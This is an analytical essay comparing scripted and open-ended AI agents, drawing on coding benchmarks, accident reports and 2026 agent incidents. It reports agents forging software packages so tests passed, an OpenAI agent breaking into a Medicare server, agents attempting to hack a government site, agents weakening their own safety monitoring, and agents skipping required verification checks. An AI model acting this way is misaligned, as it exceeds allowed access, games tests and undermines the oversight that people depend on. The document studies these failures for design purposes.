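Software engineers have compared guided and open-ended agents for longer and on many more tasks than security researchers have. Their best-known test is SWE-bench, which gives a system the code of a real open-source project and a problem reported in it. The system writes a patch, which passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the real fix. Most results are for one of two subsets, Lite (300 problems) or Verified (500 problems that human reviewers checked).

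### Agentless and SWE-agent

*SWE-agent* (2024) introduced an agent of the same name that reads and edits files and runs commands in whatever order it chooses. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench problems when a search tool gave it relevant files, and SWE-agent raised that to about 12.5%.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, doubted that the models of the time could use this freedom well. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns, and one early mistake could mislead it for the rest of the run. So they built a fixed pipeline in which the model never decides what to do next.

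The pipeline starts by locating the fault. The model picks suspicious files from a list of the project's file names, a text search adds others, and the pipeline keeps three. The model then narrows these down to particular functions and lines and writes 40 candidate patches. The pipeline runs the project's existing tests on the patches, along with a new test that the model writes to reproduce the fault. It submits the patch that occurs most often among those that do best on these tests.

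With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of the SWE-bench Lite problems at an average cost of $0.70, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. SWE-agent could open any file, yet its patches covered the right files for 58.3% of problems, compared with 69.7% for Agentless. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new subset with Agentless, then the best open-source scaffold.

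Agentless and SWE-agent used the same model but not the same number of attempts, because Agentless chose from 40 patches. SWE-agent was also a fairly weak baseline. AutoCodeRover, another open-source agent, solved 30.7% with the same model, only four problems fewer than Agentless.

### What happened as models improved

Later models allow a few more comparisons of the two designs.

| Model and subset | Fixed pipeline | Free agent |
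|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Lite | 32.0% | 18.3% (SWE-agent), 30.7% (AutoCodeRover) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Verified | 50.8% | about 49% |
| Kimi-Dev, Verified | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Kimi K2, Verified | 51.8% | 65.8% |

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained mainly for a fixed pipeline. The pipeline scored 60.4% when it could choose from 40 patches using 40 tests. With one patch and one test it scored 48.0%, almost the same as the free agent on a single attempt. The pipeline's apparent lead of 12 points therefore came from extra attempts, which a free agent could also have been given.

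Kimi K2 scored 14 points higher as a free agent than in the Agentless pipeline. The pipeline score comes from LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Verified (Agentless)*. The number of attempts may explain part of this difference too, but Yang and colleagues also point out that pipelines struggle when a fault needs several rounds of changes.

Free agents have since improved so much that a pipeline can add little. SWE-bench's maintainers now compare models using mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop whose only tool is a command line. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with this loop, for $1.29 a problem, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, for $0.10. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

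A fixed pipeline could beat 97% by at most three points, so the procedure's gain on covered problems, a − c in the break-even formula, can hardly be larger than that. If the loss on uncovered problems stayed at 30 points, as in the earlier invented example, the break-even share would fall from 25% to about 9%.

This supports the view that procedures lose value as models get stronger, but only for tasks like these. On the Cyber Defense Benchmark, a capable model left to search on its own found less than 5% of the malicious events, so c was still very low. No one seems to have published a fixed pipeline's score with a late-2026 model. LLM Stats lists only Kimi K2.

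Stronger models may also have learned the procedure during training. Yang and colleagues found that training on the separate steps of a pipeline, such as finding the right file and editing it, made it easier to turn their model into a free agent. A model trained this way may locate a problem, repair it and check the repair without being told to.

### How much the scaffold still matters

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested each of three models in three scaffolds on 642 harder software tasks. GLM-5.3's scores varied by about one point between scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7 points. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Overall, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, while the scaffold explained 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in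 another.

All three scaffolds let the model choose its own steps, though, so the experiment compares sets of tools more than levels of freedom. It suggests that strong models can do without elaborate tools on this kind of task, but it does not show how a fixed order of steps would affect them.

Older models depended much more on the scaffold. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while Vals AI measured 33.6% for the same model with mini-SWE-agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026) suggests that success rises and then flattens as a scaffold becomes more complex, but offers this as an intuition, not a finding.

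Results for the model makers' own scaffolds conflict. Vals AI found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of problems with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code, which cost about a third as much. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers software tasks beyond fixing reported problems, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored better in their makers' scaffolds, where they also explored, searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much. A richer scaffold can therefore lead an agent to explore more, although Engländer's agents used a planted solution less often when they had an editing tool.

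Different scaffolds may also miss different things. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on the 300 Lite problems. The best scaffold solved 147. Together, the five solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Running two designs might therefore catch problems that one alone would miss. However, luck probably explains some of the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed and another solved, because a model often gets a different result when it repeats a task in the same scaffold.

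Free agents also did things that a fixed pipeline rules out. In 25 of the 642 runs where Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. With the network closed, some agents forged software packages that they couldn't download, and the forgeries passed the tests until the researchers graded the patches on a clean machine. Agentless could not have done either because its model never chooses a command to run.

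### Following a company's procedure

SWE-bench gives an agent a goal and leaves the method open, while other benchmarks prescribe the steps. In *SOPBench* (2025), GPT-4o passed 69% of tests set in places such as banks and libraries, and six other models passed 31% to 49%. All seven did better with a shorter list of tools chosen to suit the task. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules. OpenAI's 2025 results for five of its models on the retail version ranged from 54.8% to 70.4%. The similarly named *SOP-Bench* (2025) covers industrial procedures, and the best agents' success rates ranged from 57% on checks of business customers to 100% on patient intake.

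All these scores come from old models, and a right answer doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used SOP-Bench to measure both whether models answered correctly and whether they followed the procedure. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models, which are also not the strongest available. They compared putting the whole procedure in the model's prompt with having a server release each step only after the model reported finishing the previous one.

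| Model | Followed the procedure (prompt → one step at a time) | Correct answers (prompt → one step at a time) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 66% → 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 82% → 79% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 87% → 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 88% → 84% |

A model counted as following the procedure if it used at least half of the tools the task called for, which is a lenient standard. Giving the models one step at a time made all of them follow the procedure more often. It also made the three larger models slightly less accurate. Ministral became slightly more accurate, but that gain could be due to chance.

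Some of the accuracy lost with step-by-step instructions had come from skipping checks. When verifying business customers, Kimi K2.5 gave 71 correct answers with the whole procedure in its prompt, but it skipped most of the verification tools in 34 of them. When it received one step at a time, it gave only 54 correct answers but used the tools in all of them. A company that wants to catch fraudsters might prefer the second method despite its lower accuracy, because a fraudulent business can have paperwork that looks fine until someone verifies it.

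### Steps in code and steps in a prompt

Qi and colleagues argue that errors in prompted steps compound over a long task. For example, if an agent carries out each step 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes every step of a 50-step procedure in only about 61% of runs (0.99 to the power of 50). The real figure may be higher because an agent can sometimes detect a skipped step and go back, but Qi and colleagues reply that whether it goes back is also a matter of probability. They add that a model tends to stop following procedural rules first, such as running a check before saving, because these require it to keep track of its place in the procedure.

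One test meant to support code control used an agent that operates a computer through the screen, with ordinary code running the loop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. The same model running its own loop completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The second figure comes from a public leaderboard, so the two agents probably differed in more than what controlled the loop. *SOP-Agent* (2025) reports a score of 99.8% for an agent that code guided through customer-service procedures, well ahead of an agent given the same procedures as text. Its developers concede that their test's design favours their method.

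Schabert and Peters' results fit the argument but limit it. Compared with the prompt, the step-by-step server raised compliance by 19 points for the smallest model but only four for Kimi K2.5, so prompted steps become more dependable as models improve. Under a stricter standard that required every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 complied less often with the server than with the prompt. That result depends on which tools count as expected for each task, and Schabert and Peters found no neutral way to decide.

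Their server is also weaker than a program that runs each check itself. The server controls when the model sees a step, but the model can still report the step as finished without doing it. Using the server made each task 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive, mainly because the model had to reread the conversation at every step.

An agent that gets its procedure from a prompt can be less reliable than a fixed pipeline and also less alert to other threats than a free agent. Suppose the phishing agent has its three checks in the prompt and skips one often enough to reduce its detection of covered threats from 95% to 85%. If the prompt still narrows its attention, it may detect only 20% of uncovered threats. The open-ended agent in the earlier example detects 85% of covered threats and 50% of uncovered ones, so the phishing agent would do worse whatever the value of q. Separate experiments have found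 each half of this problem, but nobody seems to have measured both in the same agent. The agents in *HANDBOOK.md* skipped required checks, and Shin's models left out urgent findings that a narrow task didn't mention.

### When a case doesn't fit the steps

Schabert and Peters' step-by-step agents did worst on procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, the share of answers that were both correct and compliant fell by 22 percentage points on video classification and by 14 on one version of a test for referral fraud. The agents could not check whether a later branch fitted the case better. The largest gain, 40 points, was on a test for spoofed web traffic, where models with the procedure in their prompt had often failed to follow it.

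In one set of tasks, the procedure required agents inspecting warehouse packages to use a faulty tool. The tool was supposed to check whether a barcode matched the order, but a bug made its result depend on whether the order number was even, so it was wrong in 62 of 150 cases. The step-by-step agent relied on the tool's results and got 45% of the cases right. The agent with the whole procedure in its prompt got 57% right because it bypassed the tool and read the answer from the data it had received.

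This is a rare direct example of an agent doing better because it could leave the procedure. It isn't clear evidence of alertness, since the agent might have taken the same shortcut even if the tool had worked. The step-by-step agent also had an advantage, since the researchers could see from its records exactly where the process went wrong. An organisation that reads such records can repair a faulty procedure, but until it does, the agent will repeat the same mistake.

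Designers usually handle cases outside the procedure by adding ways to recover from errors. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of exception that can disrupt an agent's work, from ambiguous goals to unavailable tools. It criticises existing recovery methods as brittle because they often have no way to escalate a case when the first fix fails. The SHIELDA system classifies each exception and picks a response that its designers wrote in advance. This extends the procedure, but the system still depends on something recognising that a problem exists.

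Records of failures can also leave out attacks that an agent missed. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, analysed 1,196 failures from the software site GitHub and found that most involved carrying out actions, particularly through tools and outside services. People report runs that crash or loop, but they may not notice anything to report when an agent completes every step and misses an attack.

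*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a compromise for computer operations, in which an agent explores new incidents freely and the system turns solutions that keep working into fixed workflows. If a workflow's results get worse, the system returns the problem to the free agent. This should work well for faults that recur and visibly persist, but a threat that the workflow silently misses would not make its results look worse.

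### What the scores leave out

None of these benchmarks gives an agent credit for noticing a danger outside its assigned task. Suppose an agent fixing a date-parsing bug sees that the same file sends users' passwords to an unknown server. SWE-bench tests the date fix, so the agent gets the same score whether or not it reports the leak. The scores therefore provide evidence about a and c, the success rates on what the task covers, but almost none about b and d. A company that chooses a scaffold by its score could unknowingly pick one that makes agents less observant.

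*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) goes a little further by counting harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, as well as completed office tasks. But it only measures harm that the agent causes, so an agent that completed its tasks without doing harm would still get full marks if it did nothing about somebody else's attack.

Existing benchmarks could fill part of this gap. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, from heavily guided tasks, which test whether it can carry one out. It proposes reporting results at several levels of guidance, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. Researchers could plant the same danger at every level and score separately whether the agent reports it. This would show how much guidance it takes before agents start to miss the danger.

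## Accident reports where a procedure did not fit the situation

Accident investigators often try to explain why nobody noticed a danger, and software benchmarks don't measure this. There are detailed accounts of a nuclear accident in 1979, a robotaxi that injured a pedestrian in 2023, and a fleet of robotaxis that stalled during a power cut in 2025.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. Pressure in the cooling system had risen, so a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes, and cooling water drained out through it.

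A light in the control room showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps then started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. They had been trained never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control. The level was rising, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Within minutes, steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the reactor ran short of water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The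 Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps running, even with the valve open.

The misleading light was a failure of collection, one of the four points at which a threat can get lost, because it did not show the valve's real position. But the main failure was in noticing. The operators could see that pressure was falling while the level rose, and 11 minutes into the accident an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, which made the important ones harder to pick out. The operators could have acted on the threat, since they were free to close a backup valve that would have stopped the leak.

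The rule about going solid was more a trained habit than a written step, but the written procedures were also poor. The Kemeny Commission found that the procedures for coolant leaks and for operating the pressurizer were inadequate. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

Like consent phishing, this threat was already known but not covered by the procedures. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps as the level rose. It caused no serious harm because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. An official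 at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another utility also raised the problem. They failed to get it into the procedures, and nobody sent the plants clear instructions.

### From events to symptoms

*Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that before the accident, plant workers had to diagnose what had gone wrong to find the right procedure. There might be one procedure for a broken steam pipe and another for a coolant leak. A crew that made the wrong diagnosis would carry out the wrong steps, even if they followed the procedure carefully.

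The industry's newer procedures start from symptoms. Operators check that a few essential functions, such as cooling the core, are continuing, without first having to diagnose what has broken. A rule could require them to keep adding water until pressure and temperature readings show that the coolant is safely below its boiling point. Under that rule, operators at Three Mile Island would have kept the pumps running even if nobody had suspected the relief valve.

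Symptom-based procedures can cover faults their designers never imagined, as long as those faults disturb something the procedures monitor. Such procedures lower q, the share of threats outside the procedure, without giving operators more freedom. A routine check of app permissions after every reported email would also lower q for the phishing agent.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, concluded that the approach could in theory produce effective guidelines. But the report raised a concern about concentrating on a few safety functions when very different accidents can share symptoms.

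### Crews in simulated emergencies

Operators had to follow the new, highly prescriptive procedures step by step. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether following the steps was enough to handle an emergency. They designed emergencies that the procedures didn't fully fit, then filmed crews at two nuclear plants responding to them on training simulators.

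| Emergency | Crews analysed | Gap in the procedure | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor coolant leaking into a low-pressure system, plant 1 | 11 | One step told crews to find and isolate the leak, but not how | 10 considered closing a valve that might stop it, and 6 closed it at once |
| Similar leak that spread to another system, plant 2 | 9 | The steps did not lead 8 of the crews to the relevant procedure | All 9 found signs of the first leak, and at least 7 tried to isolate the second |
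| Loss of water to the steam generators, with a leaking relief valve, plant 1 | 8 | No guidance on finding the leak | 5 identified the leak, and 4 closed the backup valve |
| Same faults, but crews restored the water, plant 2 | 10 | Same gap, and later steps that could undo the repair | 8 closed the backup valve, 3 of them before any leak appeared |

In the last two emergencies, the relief valve read as closed but leaked, which was nearly the same fault as at Three Mile Island. At plant 1, one crew looked for a single explanation of the falling pressure and rising level, suspected the valve, and closed the backup valve before much harm was done. Another crew saw all the same symptoms but never connected them, and considered separate faults while conditions in the reactor kept getting worse.

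At plant 2, a step in the general procedure sent crews to the right procedure for the leak into the low-pressure system if there was radiation in a neighbouring building. Six crews reached that step before the radiation appeared, and the rules gave them no reason to go back to it. Two others took a route that never reached the step. Five of the nine crews realised early that the leak wasn't ordinary because some expected signs, such as higher humidity around the reactor, were too weak or missing. A checklist that covers only whether particular warning signs are present would not have raised that suspicion.

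Following the procedure literally would sometimes have kept crews from moving on. At one step, crews had to check whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing" and return to the beginning if it wasn't. The step was meant to detect a broken steam generator, but in six of the 11 crews' simulations, pressure was falling because the plant was cooling down. Five of those six crews understood the purpose of the step and carried on.

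Crews were much less willing to act without an explicit instruction. In the third emergency, the procedure had them switch off the automatic start of the emergency pumps, with a caution that they might need to start the pumps by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions degraded, and six of the eight crews discussed starting the pumps. Four of those six decided against it because they could find nothing in the procedures telling them to. In the debriefing, six of the eight crews said they believed they had to wait for a specific threshold, although the caution let them use their judgement. Starting the pumps could have delayed the return of normal cooling, so waiting wasn't clearly wrong, but few crews showed signs of weighing this.

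An organisation may therefore gain little from adding a line such as "use your judgement" to an otherwise strict procedure. Engländer's agents responded just as weakly when the prompt told them to be curious.

Freedom to depart from the steps also led to mistakes. In the fourth emergency, crews restored the water supply by an unusual route and then returned to a procedure that included steps no longer suited to the situation, such as starting the emergency pumps. Most crews rightly skipped these steps. But two crews decided not to start the pumps while the relief valve was still leaking, because they at first thought the pressure was falling as a result of the plant cooling down.

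During an exercise at plant 2, one crew's shift supervisor noticed that a tank had ruptured, an important clue to the leak, but never told the others. The operator directing the response didn't learn of it before the exercise ended.

In each emergency, at least one crew failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues note that the plant still stayed safe, and that the procedures would eventually have led these crews to prevent serious damage to the core, though only after conditions had become much worse. A procedure can thus limit the harm from an unfamiliar fault even when it does little to help the crew identify it.

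No crew worked without procedures, so the experiment can't show whether the procedures made crews less observant.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her forward. The taxi finally stopped on top of her, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

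The car's post-collision routine included at least two responses, pulling over out of traffic and staying in place. The software chose between them based on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But here the right response was to stay in place, because a person was lying in front of the car.

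On the most direct reading, the fault lay in perception. The routine already included the right response, but the software detected a collision, misclassified it, and carried out the other response, much as the phishing agent's report went to the wrong playbook. Cruise fixed the problem by updating the "collision detection subsystem" and stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary. This reading puts the failure at noticing, one of the four points of loss.

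The fix doesn't show whether the fault was in detecting the collision or in choosing the response, though, because the same subsystem does both and Cruise could have changed either part. The recall report has a space for the cause of the defect, but Cruise gave none there. The regulator, NHTSA, quotes Cruise's description in its summary of the recall, so the summary is not independent evidence on this point.

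There is also a good case against the routine. Any classifier makes mistakes, and the two possible mistakes here were very unequal. Suppose that p is the probability that someone is under or just in front of the car, that moving the car would then do harm H, and that staying in the lane has an expected cost of S. Moving is the better choice only if

p < S / H

Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as the expected harm from blocking the lane. The car should then move only if it is more than 99.9% sure that nobody would be dragged. Just after a crash involving a pedestrian, a single judgement about the direction of an impact is unlikely to justify that much confidence. A routine that required separate evidence of a clear path before the car moved could have prevented the dragging even though the car misclassified the impact.

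The first error was in perception, and the routine had no adequate check to catch it. Letting the software choose its own steps would not have helped much by itself, because software that had misclassified the crash as a side impact might also have chosen to pull over. The car needed to check its surroundings again before moving, and it could have done so while it was stopped.

Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur, partly because the circumstances were so rare. Designers can easily leave such a rare case out of their tests. We don't know how many further crashes the pull-over routine had prevented, so we can't compare its benefits with this injury.

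### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

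Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars follow a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. A car may also request a confirmation check from Waymo's remote staff before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

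Small changes in demand can produce long delays in a system like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Most cars get a quick answer if 15 requests arrive each minute, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute and reaches 300 cars after an hour. The last car will wait 15 minutes, even though each answer takes no longer than before.

The cars detected the dark traffic lights, interpreted them correctly and sent their requests. They failed at the fourth point, action, because a car waiting for an answer could do little except stand still. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop if they are unsure. Stopping may be a reasonable precaution for one car on a quiet street, but many stationary cars at busy intersections are a hazard and can obstruct emergency vehicles. The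 procedure covered a dark traffic light but did not adequately cover thousands at once.

This weakens the case for relying on a rigid system to hand unfamiliar cases to a person, because a handover works only while someone has time to respond. If an attacker sent an ambiguous email to every employee of a company at once, an agent handling phishing reports could overwhelm the company's analysts in the same way by escalating each one.

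Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This gives the cars more freedom to act, but also better evidence to act on. The number of successful crossings somewhat supports the change, though it includes an unknown number that staff had confirmed. Waymo did not publish how often staff had stopped a car from making a dangerous move, which one would need to know to judge the risk of having fewer checks.

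Waymo also did not say how many cars stalled or how long they waited. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that the company should be much more forthcoming about the stalled cars and other recent incidents.

### The accidents that nobody investigates

Accident reports are good evidence of how a failure happened. At Three Mile Island, for instance, investigators could trace the damage back through a decision to cut the flow of cooling water, the rising water level that preceded it, and a misleading light. But such reports are poor evidence of how often similar failures happen, because an emergency that a procedure resolves usually gets no comparable report.

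Suppose that 200 emergencies at a group of plants would end in accidents without a procedure. The procedure prevents 170 of them but causes 20 new accidents in situations it doesn't fit. Investigators then see 50 accidents and correctly blame the procedure for 40% of them. Someone who read only those reports might recommend abolishing the procedure, which would quadruple the number of accidents. (These numbers are invented too, but any procedure that prevents accidents leaves fewer of them to investigate.)

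The same bias can make freedom look worse than it is. Reports on the loosely bounded AI agents that did damage in 2026 leave out the times when an agent used its freedom to find something useful. To compare the two approaches, researchers need to count successes and failures under both.

Roth and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting up the emergencies themselves and reporting on both the crews that did well and those that did badly. They left out a few runs, mainly because crew members knew the scenario or the simulation had gone off course, and none because of the result. But they chose emergencies that the procedures fitted badly, so the crews' success rates don't apply to emergencies in general.

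How far a report's explanation can be trusted also depends on who investigated. A presidential commission examined Three Mile Island and criticised the operator, the manufacturer and the regulator. The main accounts of the two robotaxi incidents come from the companies responsible, which had strong commercial reasons to present the fault as narrow and already fixed. Their descriptions of what the cars did are useful, particularly where the companies admit an error, but their explanations deserve more caution.

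### A procedure the operators set aside

The operators at Three Mile Island did harm partly by not following a written procedure, though people often cite the accident as an example of following training too rigidly.

A pipe carried whatever escaped through the relief valve to a drain tank. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in this pipe meant the valve was open. Under another, operators were supposed to close the backup valve once the pipe reached 130°F. During the accident, the temperature peaked at 285°F. The shift supervisor remembered readings around 230°F, but he and his crew didn't treat them as a sign of an open valve.

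They had plausible reasons for this. The relief valve or another valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe was normally hot, and the supervisor had seen readings of about 200°F before. He also knew the relief valve had opened briefly, and he expected the pipe to take time to cool. But a crew that followed the 130°F rule would have closed the backup valve and stopped the leak without needing to work out where the water was going.

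An automatic system that applied the rule literally might have prevented the accident. But it would also have closed the backup valve during normal operation, because a small leak kept the pipe hot, and the operators might then have disabled the system as a nuisance. The plant could have avoided this problem by repairing the leak, which would have made a hot pipe a reliable warning again.

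## The pressure to loosen agents, and ways to widen what they notice

Missing an attack and being slow to stop one are different problems, but people often propose giving agents more autonomy to fix both.

### The case for more autonomy

Security vendors such as Dropzone AI and Microsoft make this case most often, but their claims are better evidence of what is on sale than of what works. The market for agents is clearly growing. TechInformed reports that the research firm Gartner predicted up to 40% of large organisations' applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, compared with less than 5% in 2025. But the forecast covers only how widely agents will be used, and a task-specific agent can be tightly guided. Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents showed that organisations can adopt agents quickly without giving them much freedom.

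The other argument is about speed. A speaker quoted in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* expects that if attackers use agents, defenders will have to respond at the same speed with the same tools, so he says deciding on guardrails would be critical. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has issued guidance on defensive measures as public bodies and critical infrastructure face more AI-driven attacks.

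Faster attacks are a good reason to automate the response, but not to abandon scripts. A script can disable an account in seconds, whereas an open-ended agent has to work out what to do first. A scripted response falls behind an attack when it has no step for that attack or has to wait for someone's approval. Suppose an agent needs two minutes to recognise the payroll attack and an analyst needs four hours to approve disabling the attacker's app. Recognising the attack instantly would shorten the delay by less than 1%. To shorten it substantially, the company would have to change the approval rule, which it could do as easily for a guided agent as for an open-ended one.

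### What loose bounds cost in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

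The agent found that it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or kept lasting access.

After a review of billions of agent runs, OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. Four weeks later, it emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare. The email sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

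Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that don't report such incidents quickly or allow independent checks of their models.

*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. The cases OpenAI disclosed in September involved public information from the financial regulator and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a rudimentary, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department website. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their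 own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

These incidents don't show how often open-ended agents misbehave. OpenAI found the Medicare breach among billions of runs, and nobody has published a count of the useful things its agents did with the same freedom. But a guided agent whose program could only download named statistical tables could not have broken into the server.

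The Medicare agent also suggests that giving an agent freedom to look can be harmful. Its task was only to find information, and it broke into a computer to get it.

### What governments recommend

Two sets of official recommendations from 2026 deal with limits on agents. The newer set is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) Its ten voluntary practices mainly concern organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models.

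The three agencies recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires, telling it the scope of the task and any restrictions, and limiting its network connections to an approved list where possible. Developers should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and should design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses and configuration mistakes, as the Medicare agent did.

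None of these limits fixes the order of an agent's steps, so an open-ended agent could still follow clues freely within them. But the practices call for the people in charge to have a fixed policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and is enforced automatically. Like any procedure, that policy will have gaps, but a separate practice of monitoring for unexpected activity may catch some of what it misses.

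NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that obeys a planted instruction falls outside this definition because an attacker instructed it. Training a model to resist planted instructions therefore wouldn't stop agents that overreach on their own. Restricting what an agent can access helps in both cases.

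The older recommendations are stricter. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced in May, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. CISA wrote it with the NSA, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

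One of their invented scenarios shows why the task description alone is a weak limit on what an agent does. An organisation gives an agent write access across its file system to install security updates. An insider asks it to install the latest update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. A phishing agent that could write to every mailbox would have the same weakness, even if its designers had scripted its steps.

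Taken literally, the advice about sensitive material would rule out the phishing agent, because it reads employees' mail. Organisations are unlikely to go that far. The agencies also suggest considering whether to eliminate a repetitive process instead of automating it. For consent phishing, that could mean not letting staff approve outside apps.

### Looking and acting

Permission to stop an attack doesn't help if the agent doesn't notice the attack. So, as in the phishing example, when an agent misses an attack, there is reason to have it look more widely, and there is reason to let it change more only if it notices an attack but doesn't act.

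Most of the failures in the experiments were failures to notice or report. Williams's radiologists were free to report the breast mass, and Sun and colleagues' coding agents were free to warn the user about an insecure file. The stalled Waymo cars are the clearest example of a failure to act.

Wider access lets an agent look at more, but the SecRespond agents and Engländer's agents showed that permission to look isn't enough. Widening what an agent notices also means getting it to look, through a required step, a question or a second reader.

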